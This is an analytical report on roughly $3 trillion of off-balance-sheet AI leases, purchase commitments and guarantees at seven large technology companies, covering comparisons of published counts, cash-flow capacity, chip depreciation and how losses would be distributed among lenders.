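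On these assumptions, the leases and purchase contracts are worth about three times the companies' $800 billion of debt, compared with 3.8 times at face value. The ratio is similar if future interest is added to the debt instead. If the debt has an average of ten years to run and carries 5 percent interest, the companies will pay about $1.2 trillion in principal and interest, and the commitments at face value are about 2.6 times that. The Fed was right to warn against the simple ratio, but the commitments are still far larger than the debt in a fairer comparison.

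### Meta's rent and its guarantee on the same campus

For the Hyperion campus in Louisiana, the count includes Meta's rent for the first four years, about $12.3 billion, and its $28 billion guarantee of the campus's value. Together they come to $40.3 billion, although the campus will cost only about $27 billion to develop. Adding them is not double counting, because Meta could owe both in full if it left after paying four years of rent and the campus was then worthless. Cape Fear Advisors note that Meta also adds the two when it reports its maximum exposure.

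Meta can extend the lease to as long as 20 years, according to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* analysis. The table assumes constant rent and a guaranteed value that is still $28 billion after four years.

| Outcome | Rent | Guarantee payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta leaves after four years, and the campus has kept its value | $12.3 billion | Nothing | $12.3 billion |
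| Meta leaves after four years, and the campus is worth $14 billion | $12.3 billion | $14 billion | $26.3 billion |
| Meta leaves after four years, and the campus is worthless | $12.3 billion | $28 billion | $40.3 billion |
| Meta stays for 20 years | $61.5 billion | Nothing | $61.5 billion |

The $40.3 billion in the count is the most that Meta could owe if it left at the first opportunity. If it stayed, Meta would pay about 50% more but could use the campus for the full 20 years. The $40.3 billion is therefore neither the most likely cost nor the highest possible one.

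### A chip order that appears twice

Orders for chips are a clearer case of double counting. Suppose a cloud company orders $10 billion of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia orders $3 billion of memory and manufacturing to build them. The Fed's count includes both orders, so it rises by $13 billion. But the cloud company will spend only $10 billion, and Nvidia can pay its suppliers out of that money.

The right correction depends on the purpose. Subtracting Nvidia's $3 billion gives the amount the seven companies will spend on AI equipment, while subtracting the cloud company's $10 billion, which it owes to another of the seven, gives the amount they owe everyone else. Both contracts remain in force under either correction, so Nvidia would still owe its suppliers $3 billion if the cloud company failed to pay.

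Nvidia's accounts give a rough limit on the overlap in spending. Its $279 billion in supply commitments equals about 9 percent of Cape Fear Advisors' $3.18 trillion total. Many of these commitments are for parts that Nvidia will need in 2028, and its customers seem to have signed few contracts that far ahead. If Nvidia spreads each year's payments evenly, it will pay about $135 billion by July 2027. Even if the cloud companies in the count had already ordered every system that will use the parts this pays for, the overlap would be about 4 percent of the total. Sales to other customers reduce the overlap, while Broadcom's orders for parts add to it.

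The correction for what the seven owe everyone else could be much larger, but it can't be calculated from the published totals because the cloud companies generally do not disclose how much they have ordered from each supplier.

### Obligations outside the count

The total covers the commitments of seven companies, most of which have strong credit. It leaves out what OpenAI, Anthropic, CoreWeave and the data center developers owe, except where one of the seven has guaranteed it.

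Nvidia's guarantee for the campus in Ohio is the kind of promise the Fed counts. The count excludes the rent OpenAI owes SB Energy, SB Energy's construction costs, and the power plants planned for the site. SB Energy has said it has no agreement with any government body to fund the plants.

For Anthropic's chip financing, the total likewise includes Broadcom's guarantee but not Anthropic's own lease payments. Anthropic also buys computing capacity from Amazon and Alphabet, two of the seven companies. The Fed did not subtract the income due under such contracts from what the companies owe.

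Zhao reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, gets most of its revenue from multiyear take-or-pay contracts, including one with Microsoft, and uses these contracts to support its borrowing. Microsoft's promise to CoreWeave belongs in the count, but CoreWeave's debts and leases do not. *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in one recent quarter CoreWeave had revenue of $2.6 billion and an operating loss of $49 million before interest of $640 million, which was about a quarter of its revenue. Its newest loans cost more than 9 percent a year, and a landlord building for it borrowed at nearly 10 percent.

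Adding these companies' obligations to the $3 trillion would not give a reliable total for the industry. In Ohio, for example, OpenAI's rent will repay SB Energy's construction loans, and Nvidia has guaranteed part of that rent, so adding the rent, the loans and the guarantee would count much of the same money three times. Leaving these companies out of the $3 trillion matters more for judging risk than for measuring size. CoreWeave and the AI labs are more likely to default than Microsoft or Alphabet, and the seven companies' commitments don't show how much the weaker companies owe or when they must pay.

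The count also excludes plans without signed contracts. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American data center buildout will require about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. The $3 trillion in commitments would cover less than a third of that even if all of it went to the buildout, and some of it is for foreign projects or spending that has little to do with data centers.

### Other counts

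Several newspapers, banks and rating agencies have added up the same kinds of commitments. In July 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found $1.65 trillion at five companies, in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*. *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) reproduced the total from the companies' filings, with $821.4 billion in leases that had not yet started and $829.2 billion in purchase and construction commitments. Alphabet's next quarterly report raised the total to $2.14 trillion.

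Peter Rudegeair and Peter Santilli published the *Wall Street Journal*'s count in August. MBI Deep Dives' *Big Tech Off-Balance Sheet Concerns* gives their article's title as *Why Big Tech's AI Spending Is $3 Trillion Higher Than It Seems*. They found "some $3 trillion" of commitments at nine companies, as quoted in FlowingData's *Trillions of dollars in AI spending not in the balance sheet yet*. The nine are the Fed's seven plus the chip designer AMD and the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Dong Jing (董静) divides the amount into about $1.2 trillion of leases that have not yet started and $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments in *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*.

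Morgan Stanley studied the same seven companies as the Fed. In a report on 25 August, a team led by Todd Castagno put the companies' commitments at more than $3.1 trillion, including $890 billion at Alphabet, according to 金融界's *大摩：AI相关表外承诺规模突破3万亿美元* (2026). Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* appears to describe the same analysis, and reports $1.1 trillion of leases and $1.7 trillion of purchases. Moody's counted about $2.8 trillion at the five large cloud companies, up from $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026).

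The highest figure, just over $4 trillion, comes from the Bank of England, which published its own *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November. The figure is an estimate of potential exposure and includes debt that the companies had already issued, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists six companies in the Bank's count and adds that the Bank did not present the figure as a loss.

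| Count | Companies | Published | Items included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | July 2026 | Leases and purchases | $1.65 trillion |
| *Wall Street Journal* | The Fed's seven, AMD, SpaceX | August 2026 | Mainly leases and purchases | About $3 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | The Fed's seven | August 2026 | Leases, purchases, guarantees and other support | More than $3.1 trillion |
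| Moody's | The same five as Nikkei | September 2026 | Leases, purchases and guarantees | About $2.8 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Seven | November 2026 | Leases, other contracts and guarantees | More than $3 trillion |
| Bank of England | The same five as Nikkei, SpaceX | November 2026 | Leases, purchases, guarantees, backup facilities and recorded debt | Just over $4 trillion |
| Cape Fear Advisors | The Fed's seven | November 2026 | Leases, purchases and guarantees | $3.18 trillion |

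The *Journal*'s total is no higher than the others even though it covers two more companies, partly because it came out before Nvidia's July accounts, which added $160 billion of supply commitments. Including those commitments would bring the *Journal*'s leases and purchases to nearly $3.3 trillion.

Timing also explains most of the difference between Morgan Stanley's and Cape Fear Advisors' figures for purchases. Cape Fear Advisors found $1.93 trillion, about $230 billion more. Morgan Stanley published its report the day before Nvidia's filing, so the same $160 billion accounts for about 70 percent of the gap.

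The leases and purchases in Morgan Stanley's estimate add up to $2.8 trillion, which leaves about $300 billion for guarantees and other support. That is well above the $115 billion of guarantees counted by Cape Fear Advisors. Morgan Stanley may have included Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, signed eight days earlier. Adding that guarantee to Cape Fear's figure would bring it to $220 billion.

The Bank of England's figure is harder to reconcile because it excludes Nvidia and Broadcom. Moody's $2.8 trillion for the five cloud companies plus roughly $700 billion of their debt comes to $3.5 trillion. SpaceX and the backup facilities must make up some of the remaining $500 billion or so. Newer accounts could explain more of it, since the five companies' leases that had not yet started had reached about $1.3 trillion by late November.

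Counts that cover the same companies at about the same date agree well. Morgan Stanley found more than $2.7 trillion at the five cloud companies, close to Moody's $2.8 trillion. But the analysts all relied largely on the same notes to the companies' accounts, so their agreement is only weak evidence of how much the companies will eventually pay, though it is good evidence that the analysts added correctly. If Alphabet's disclosed minimum understates what it will spend, for instance, every count that uses the minimum has the same error.

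### "Hidden debt"

Some headlines accuse the companies of hiding debt. *Alphabet, Meta, and Microsoft Are Hiding $3 Trillion in Debt* (Duprey, 2026) uses the *Journal*'s total. *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) uses Nikkei's and compares the practice to Enron's, while also calling it legal.

Leung argued that the $1.65 trillion was neither hidden nor debt. It included no borrowing, and Leung could rebuild it from public filings because the companies had disclosed it. The five companies in Nikkei's count had borrowed about $430 billion, which they reported in their balance sheets and debt notes. The comparison with Enron is poor because Enron's managers misled investors about what its partnerships owed.

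Nikkei's article also used "debt" loosely for amounts on the balance sheet. It compared the $1.65 trillion with about $1.35 trillion of recorded debt, more than three times the borrowings that Leung found. The $1.35 trillion must include other liabilities, such as leases that have started and, probably, unpaid bills. This made the commitments look only about 1.2 times as large as the companies' debt, when they were 3.8 times as large as the companies' borrowings.

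The word "debt" describes the leases better than the purchase contracts. Under the lease example's assumptions, the $1.0 trillion of unstarted leases would add a total of about $690 billion in long-term liabilities as each lease began. An order for servers usually becomes an ordinary bill on delivery, and the buyer soon pays it. Contracts for computing capacity often never become long-term liabilities. Zhao explains that if the customer does not control particular chips or racks, the contract is generally not a lease, and the customer records the cost as it uses the service.

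The headlines are right that these are binding contracts that a reader who looks only at the balance sheet will miss. Leung also rejected the idea that the contracts were optional spending plans. Axios noted that companies could in theory renegotiate them, but Zhao warned that this would be difficult where developers and suppliers had already borrowed against them. Most of the $3 trillion could accurately be described as disclosed commitments that are not yet debt.

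### "$3.8 trillion of debt"

The $3.8 trillion figure is the sum of the seven companies' debt and their other commitments. *Fed governor flags $3.8 trillion in AI obligations* (Mark, 2026) attributes this sum to Barr. In the passages Lichtenberg quoted, Barr gave the two amounts separately. The Fed had warned that the two amounts were not directly comparable.

The $3.8 trillion figure is defensible as a rough sum of obligations, the word Mark's headline used. A payment is not normally both a recorded debt and an unrecorded commitment, so adding the two counts few payments twice. The Bank of England also combined debt and commitments, under the cautious label "potential exposure".

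Only about a fifth of the total is debt. The total also combines figures from different dates. Barr expected the debt to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026, whereas the commitments on the Fed's chart are from June. The companies borrowed for many reasons, and some of their older bonds are unrelated to AI.

Companies can also pay for these commitments with money they have already borrowed. Suppose a company sells a $10 billion bond and keeps the cash to pay for $10 billion of servers it has ordered. The sum includes both, for a total of $20 billion. But once the company uses the cash to pay for the servers, it owes only the $10 billion bond, plus interest. The $3.8 trillion therefore overstates how much more money the companies have to raise or earn, by an amount that depends on how much borrowed cash they still hold.

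## Whether the seven companies can meet the commitments

The worry about the $3 trillion rests on three premises:

1. The companies must pay even if demand for AI is weak.
2. The payments are large compared with the cash the companies bring in.
3. The revenue meant to cover the payments depends on the same demand.

Most of the payments would fall due even in a slump, and some of the companies could afford them much more easily than others. Alphabet has promised its suppliers most of its present cash flow for the next four years, and Oracle has been spending far more than it earns. Microsoft is in a stronger position than either. The premise about revenue fits the cloud businesses well but fits advertising, retail and office software poorly, and these still bring in much of the money.

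### What a slump would and would not cancel

Leases and purchase contracts make up about 96 percent of the Fed's total, and companies generally cannot cancel either because demand is weak. Guarantees are most likely to come due in a slump. In a passage that Cape Fear Advisors quote, the Fed wrote that through such connections "the largest technology firms may absorb losses" in a downturn.

Some commitments are less firm. Nvidia can reschedule or cancel part of its supply arrangements, some of Microsoft's leases depend on conditions, and a developer with no other tenant might accept a lower rent. Late delivery also postpones payment. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft invested about $5 billion less than planned because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. The companies don't disclose how much of the $3 trillion could be reduced or delayed in these ways, so it is safer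 to assume that most of it is firm.

The companies have far more freedom over spending they have not yet contracted for. If demand fell, they could immediately stop signing new leases and placing new orders. The commitments therefore set a minimum for future spending, and the companies would have trouble meeting them only if cash flow in a bad year fell below that minimum and lenders would not cover the gap.

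### Cash flow in the third quarter of 2026

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in after paying suppliers, staff and taxes. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its savings.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $45 billion | About $79 billion | −$33.5 billion |
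| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Under $64 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |

The free cash flow figures come from 第一财经, as do the capital expenditure figures for all but Amazon. I estimated Amazon's at about $79 billion by subtracting the other three companies' figures from the combined total of just over $210 billion in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Adding capital expenditure to free cash flow gives operating cash flow for Amazon and Alphabet, but overstates it for Microsoft, whose capital expenditure includes finance leases that it pays for over time.

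Together the four companies spent about $26 billion more than they brought in. Amazon's shortfall was larger than that, and the other three together brought in more than they spent. Amazon's $42.4 billion outflow covers the twelve months to September, although *Amazon's $42.4 Billion Cash Burn Delivers Final Blow In a Rough Week* (Yildirim, 2026) treats it as one quarter's result. Nearly four-fifths of it came in the last three of those months, so the outflow is speeding up.

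Alphabet's result for the quarter was worse than its underlying position because it paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of the AI chips it now sells. Its shares still fell more than 12 percent, the largest one-day drop since it went public. Meta's shares also fell after it reported, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

Oracle has the least cash to spare. In the quarter that ended in November 2025, its operations generated $2.1 billion in cash and it spent $12.0 billion on capital expenditure. The chip designers have the most, because other companies own the factories that make their chips. Broadcom's free cash flow was about $7.5 billion in its quarter to early November 2025. Nvidia's was about $22 billion in its quarter to late October, and its revenue has since doubled.

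Spending is still rising. The four companies in the table had spent more than $515 billion by September and plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter. According to Yicai (第一财经), the industry expects the big companies' capital expenditure to reach $1.3 trillion in 2027. Operating cash flow would have to grow very fast to cover that, or the companies would have to borrow much of the difference.

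### The St. Louis Fed's study of ten companies

A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper published on 19 November 2026 found a similar split between data center builders and chipmakers. The paper covered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It compared the quarters from late 2024 to mid-2026 with a period before ChatGPT's release, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

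| Quarterly average, late 2024 to mid-2026 | Data center builders | Chipmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $197.5 billion | $41.0 billion |
| Investment | $196.4 billion | $22.7 billion |
| Net new debt | $30.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| Share of operating cash flow paid to shareholders | 13.6 percent | 34.4 percent |

In the earlier period, the builders took on only $3.2 billion of net debt a quarter and paid shareholders 27.1 percent of their cash flow. The chipmakers changed in the opposite direction, from borrowing about $1.1 billion a quarter to repaying debt, and they raised the share of cash flow they paid out.

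The builders' investment figure is too high to be capital expenditure alone. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent a little over $400 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, or about $100 billion a quarter, and Apple and IBM spend much less. The figure presumably includes other kinds of investment. Data center spending therefore took up less of the builders' cash over the study period than the table suggests. By the third quarter of 2026, however, capital expenditure alone exceeded operating cash flow at three of the four companies in the earlier table.

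Some of the study's findings are reassuring. Debt at the ten companies fell from nearly 30 percent of assets in 2023 to roughly 25 percent in early 2026, while the ratio at other listed American companies stayed near 34 percent. The ten would have to lose about a quarter of the value of their assets to reach that level. The builders also pay shareholders about $27 billion a quarter in dividends and share buybacks, which they could cut without breaking a contract.

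But the 25 percent ratio excludes future leases and purchases. If it also holds for the seven companies in the Fed's count, which owe about $800 billion, they would have $3.2 trillion of assets. Their unstarted leases will add roughly $690 billion of liabilities and assets of the same value, which would raise the ratio to about 38 percent. The calculation is rough, since other companies have leases too and the seven will have more assets by the time theirs begin. Even so, the seven could lose most of their advantage over other companies without issuing another bond.

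### The payments year by year

The total falls due over 20 years, so it does not show how much the companies must pay in any one year. Nvidia provides the most useful schedule. As of July 2026, it expected to pay suppliers $87 billion in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027 and $88 billion in the next. Its revenue in the latest quarter was $115.8 billion, or about $463 billion at an annual rate, so each year's payments equal about 19 percent of revenue. If revenue halved, they would still be only 38 percent. Nvidia could probably still pay its suppliers, but it would own many parts it could not use and would take large charges on them.

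The other six companies disclose less, but a simplified schedule gives the scale. It uses Cape Fear Advisors' totals for June 2026 and these assumptions:

- Alphabet pays its $707 billion of long-term purchase commitments evenly until the end of 2030.
- The remaining purchase contracts, apart from Nvidia's, total $944 billion and fall due evenly over five years.
- A quarter of the $1.14 trillion of leases begins at the start of each year from 2027 to 2030, and each lease runs for 15 years.

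The last column compares the payments with $700 billion, roughly what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would bring in over a year at the third quarter's rate.

| Year | Purchases | Rent | Total | Share of $700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $346 billion | $19 billion | $365 billion | 52 percent |
| 2028 | $346 billion | $38 billion | $384 billion | 55 percent |
| 2029 | $346 billion | $57 billion | $403 billion | 58 percent |
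| 2030 | $346 billion | $76 billion | $422 billion | 60 percent |
| 2031 | $94 billion | $76 billion | $170 billion | 24 percent |

Rent makes up only 5 to 18 percent of the payments from 2027 to 2030, although the leases attract the most attention because they last so long. Its share rises to about 45 percent in 2031, once most of the purchase contracts have ended. Most of the purchase payments are already part of planned capital expenditure, because they will pay for the servers and equipment in the companies' investment plans. Adding the commitments to planned capital expenditure and comparing the total with cash flow would therefore count much of the same money twice.

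On these assumptions, operating cash flow could fall by about 40 percent and still cover the payments in 2030. By that point, the companies would have stopped nearly all other investment and all payments to shareholders. A fall that large would be extraordinary for businesses of this kind, but the margin is shrinking because the companies have signed many more contracts since June.

The burden also varies widely between companies. Alphabet's purchase commitments alone would cost about $157 billion a year, or 83 percent of its operating cash flow, annualized from the third quarter and excluding the fine. Some of that money buys parts for systems Alphabet will sell, so the sales should help pay for them. Microsoft's $329 billion of leases that have not yet started would cost about $22 billion a year over 15 years, roughly a tenth of its cash flow, and Meta's $356 billion would take just under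 a fifth of its cash flow. Neither company's figure includes purchases.

Of the seven companies, Oracle has committed to the most rent relative to its means. In November 2025 it had $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, mostly with terms of 15 to 19 years. Spread over 17 years, they would cost about $15 billion a year, or two-thirds of the $22 billion in cash its operations had brought in over the previous twelve months. Oracle needs the new data centers to produce much more revenue than that rent, and it expects them to.

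### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

Much of the cloud companies' future revenue is already under contract. Microsoft's commercial backlog, the revenue customers have agreed to pay but Microsoft has not yet earned, reached $677 billion in September 2026, up 73 percent in a year. This would be strong evidence that Microsoft can meet its own commitments if the customers were numerous and financially sound.

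A large part of Microsoft's backlog comes from OpenAI, which is unprofitable. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion backlog at the time, or roughly $281 billion. If that amount has not changed, all other customers together account for about $396 billion of the current backlog. Oracle depends on OpenAI even more. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, which would be more than half of the $523 billion backlog Oracle reported that November.

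Anthropic is the other large buyer. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, it disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Amazon, Alphabet and Broadcom supply its computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so much of that spending should become revenue for companies in the Fed's count.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. Its $895 billion in commitments equals about 13 years of revenue at that rate. If the commitments fell due evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current annual revenue rate of $68 billion. But its revenue grew about 47 percent in that quarter, and another quarter of similar growth would raise the annual rate to about $100 billion. Anthropic can plausibly meet its commitments if it keeps growing,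 but probably not if its revenue stalls near the present level.

OpenAI's promises have been less stable. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. Three months later, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030, or about $120 billion a year. The two figures may not cover the same things. Still, OpenAI seems to have had more room to revise its plans than a cloud company that has signed a 15-year lease to serve it.

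Some of the seven also help pay for their customers' purchases. Amazon and Alphabet are investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to invest in it. Critics call it circular financing when a supplier invests in or guarantees its own customer. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on computing capacity that costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit. But it has $6 billion less cash than before, and its shares in the lab may not be worth $10 billion.

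The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that such financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". That is a fair criticism of the backlogs, but it applies less to the labs' own sales. The writer Benjamin Todd estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion of annualised revenue by July 2026. That money comes from their own customers. As these sales grow, the labs can pay more of their computing bills without new investment from their suppliers.

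### Profits, growth and spare capacity

Defenders of the spending point first to how fast AI revenue is growing. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39 percent to $46.0 billion, Microsoft's Azure revenue rose 48 percent to about $33.2 billion, and Google's cloud revenue doubled to about $30.7 billion. These businesses are also profitable. Operating profit was about 39 percent of revenue at Amazon's cloud division and 36 percent at Google's.

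The three cloud businesses together brought in about $39 billion more than a year earlier. Over the same year, quarterly capital expenditure at the three companies and Meta rose by about $96 billion. Given this gap, the companies need several more years of rapid growth. The gap does not prove that the investment is a mistake, because a data center finished this year will earn revenue for many years, and Meta earns its return mainly through better-targeted advertising, which the cloud figure does not include.

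Forecasters mostly expect cash flow to recover, but slowly. S&P forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX will have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and will not recover until 2029, according to 第一财经. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) cites a projection by the economist Torsten Slok that free cash flow will start rising in 2028. It also argues that the companies were largely protected from rising bond yields while they could fund their own spending, but may not be now. The direct effect of higher yields is modest. At the pace of borrowing in the St. Louis Fed's study, an extra percentage point of interest would add about $1.2 billion to annual costs for each year's new debt.

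A second defence is that the companies have other large businesses. Amazon's cloud division provides less than a quarter of its revenue, and Meta's third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26 percent, came almost entirely from advertising. If businesses lost interest in AI models, people would still shop on Amazon and advertisers would still pay Meta. This best answers the premise that revenue and commitments depend on the same demand. The defence is weaker for Oracle, which has no comparable source of cash, and would be weaker in a recession that hurt both advertising and AI.

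Defenders also argue that a company with too much capacity can use it for its own products or rent it to someone else. A company with spare servers would easily find customers at present, since Microsoft is waiting for capacity that suppliers are late in delivering, and Anthropic blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for much of its third-quarter loss. In an industry-wide slump, though, all the cloud companies would have spare servers at once, and rental prices would fall.

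The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reached a similar judgment in January 2026. Its paper *Financing the AI boom* described the risks to financial stability as moderate but concluded that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high expectations for their earnings.

### How long chips keep their value

The resale value of spare capacity depends largely on the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment and $2.6 billion is for the building and its power supply. The computing equipment, which ages fastest, is therefore about two-thirds of the cost.

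Cloud companies have mostly spread the cost of their servers over five to six years in their accounts. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two to three years would be more realistic for AI chips and that the longer periods would inflate the industry's profits by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Amazon had already shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI, while Meta had lengthened its estimate to five and a half. Feeley (2026) argues in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* that lenders are relying on collateral "with a short clock".

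For the campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, the choice makes a large difference:

| Assumed life of the chips | Yearly cost of equipment | Yearly cost of building and power, over 25 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $0.93 billion | $0.10 billion | $1.04 billion |
| Three years | $1.87 billion | $0.10 billion | $1.97 billion |

Chip suppliers and their customers reply that old chips are still earning money. Nvidia's Colette Kress said in November 2025 that chips the company had shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity. The same month, Michael Intrator, the head of the cloud company CoreWeave, said his company had rented out a batch of three-year-old chips again at 95 percent of the original price.

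Both sides may be right, but about different market conditions. An owner will keep running an old chip as long as the rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run, the rent can fall by three-quarters before the owner switches it off. When computing capacity is scarce, customers rent old chips because they can't get new ones, which keeps rents high. In a glut, they would choose newer chips that do more work for each unit of electricity, and the rent on old ones could drop below 50 cents an hour within a year or two. Capacity was short in 2025 and 2026, so evidence from those years is a poor guide to resale prices in a slump.

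The shorter a chip's life, the more the companies must spend to make their signed contracts worthwhile, though the amount they owe under those contracts stays the same. A 15-year building lease outlasts two or three generations of chips, and the building earns nothing without them. If the chips in the 200-megawatt campus last five years, the tenant will buy three sets during the lease, for $16.8 billion at constant prices. The Fed's $3 trillion includes only the sets it has already ordered. In a slump the tenant could save money by not replacing worn-out chips, but it would still owe rent on the empty building.

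### The comparison with the telecom boom

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that grew much more slowly than they expected. Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Much of the cable lay unused for years. According to 第一财经, the Fed thinks the data center buildout may soon outpace that boom, based on the companies' capital expenditure. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending on the buildout will be about 3.6 percent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a higher share than the telecom, railroad or electrification booms reached.

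The comparison with the telecom companies is weakest on finances. Many of those companies were young and had little money apart from what they borrowed. The largest cloud companies earn big profits from older businesses, and those profits paid for much of their building until 2026. Cloud companies are also short of capacity now, whereas the telecom companies laid cable far ahead of demand.

The comparison with the telecom bust is stronger for the companies around these seven. Telecom equipment makers lent money to their own customers, and Lucent, the largest in the United States, had promised more than $8 billion of such financing by 2000. When the customers failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the sales. Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI and Broadcom's for Anthropic expose the two chip designers to the same double risk, though both are much more profitable than Lucent was.

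The telecom companies also had longer-lasting assets. Fibre stays usable for decades, and later owners bought the unused cable cheaply and eventually filled it with traffic. Later owners might also find new uses for data center buildings and grid connections, but most of the money goes to chips, which would be worth little by then.

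## Who would bear the losses if AI demand fell short

When a data center loses its tenant, its contracts determine who loses money first. This is usually the owner, followed by the junior lenders and then the senior lenders. A large technology company that has guaranteed the project bears some of these losses.

### Losses at one campus

Suppose a developer builds a campus for $10 billion and rents it to an AI start-up for 20 years. The developer puts in $1 billion of equity. It borrows $7 billion at 6 percent from senior lenders, who have the first claim on the rent and the campus, and $2 billion at 9 percent from junior lenders, who rank behind them. It repays both loans in equal yearly amounts over the 20 years.

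The rent leaves $950 million a year after running costs. Senior lenders get $610 million, junior lenders get $220 million, and the developer keeps $120 million. This income is about 1.15 times the debt payments, so if it fell by more than 13 percent, the developer could no longer pay all its lenders out of it. Meta's Hyperion campus has the same thin margin, according to Xu Chao (许超) in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*.

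Suppose demand for AI falls and the start-up stops paying rent soon after it moves in. The developer's income ends at once. A cash reserve might cover the loans for a few months, but after that the developer misses payments, and the senior lenders can take control of the campus. They look for another tenant, and if nobody will pay enough rent, they sell it. The senior lenders must get back their full $7 billion before the junior lenders get anything, and the developer gets only what is left after both are repaid.

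The table shows each party's loss at four sale prices. It excludes unpaid interest, legal costs and the small part of the loans already repaid. In the version with a guarantee, a large technology company has promised to cover up to $3 billion of the senior lenders' losses.

| Sale price | Developer | Junior lenders | Senior lenders, no guarantee | Senior lenders, with guarantee | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
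| $9 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $8 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $6 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |

In the last row, the guarantee moves $3 billion of the loss from the senior lenders to the guarantor. The total loss is still $7 billion, and the developer and junior lenders lose as much as they would without the guarantee. A guarantee of the full rent would protect them too, because the guarantor would pay the $950 million each year and the developer could keep paying its lenders.

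Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes losses falling in a similar order in Anthropic's chip financing, where Broadcom backs only the $30 billion of senior notes. If Anthropic defaulted before repaying any of the notes and the equipment sold for $25 billion, the junior investors and the vehicle's owners would lose their entire $5.3 billion. Broadcom would pay the remaining $5 billion owed on the senior notes, so the senior investors would lose nothing.

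### Who owns the riskier debt

The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles hold the riskier debt and equity in these projects. In the invented campus, they would hold mainly the $2 billion junior loan and perhaps some of the equity.

High-yield bond funds and life insurers would cope with losses differently. High-yield bond funds buy the bonds of companies that rating agencies consider more likely to default. Their investors can usually withdraw money on any business day, so a fund may have to sell bonds when prices are low. A life insurer pays most of its claims many years from now and can often wait for prices to recover. But it cannot wait out a default, and insurers' leverage is high by historical standards, according to 第一财经.

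Business development companies are American funds that lend mostly to mid-sized businesses and sell shares to the public. They were under pressure before any large data center default. The same report notes that their prices had fallen, that investors were withdrawing more than they put in, and that funds were still limiting withdrawals. The final losses would fall on those who put money into all these institutions, including savers and pension funds.

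The Fed did not give an amount for each group, and outside estimates are rough. An analysis published by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business puts private credit for data centers at about $200 billion but calls this the analyst's own estimate, not an observed total. Slides by Van Nieuwerburgh for Columbia Business School give $200 billion to $250 billion. They also estimate that the five largest private lenders have 60 to 70 percent of the market, so trouble at one of them could leave many developers without a source of new loans.

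Some of this lending is secured by chips, which are weaker collateral than buildings. According to Chicago Booth, specialist cloud companies have borrowed about $35 billion directly against their chips and other assets.

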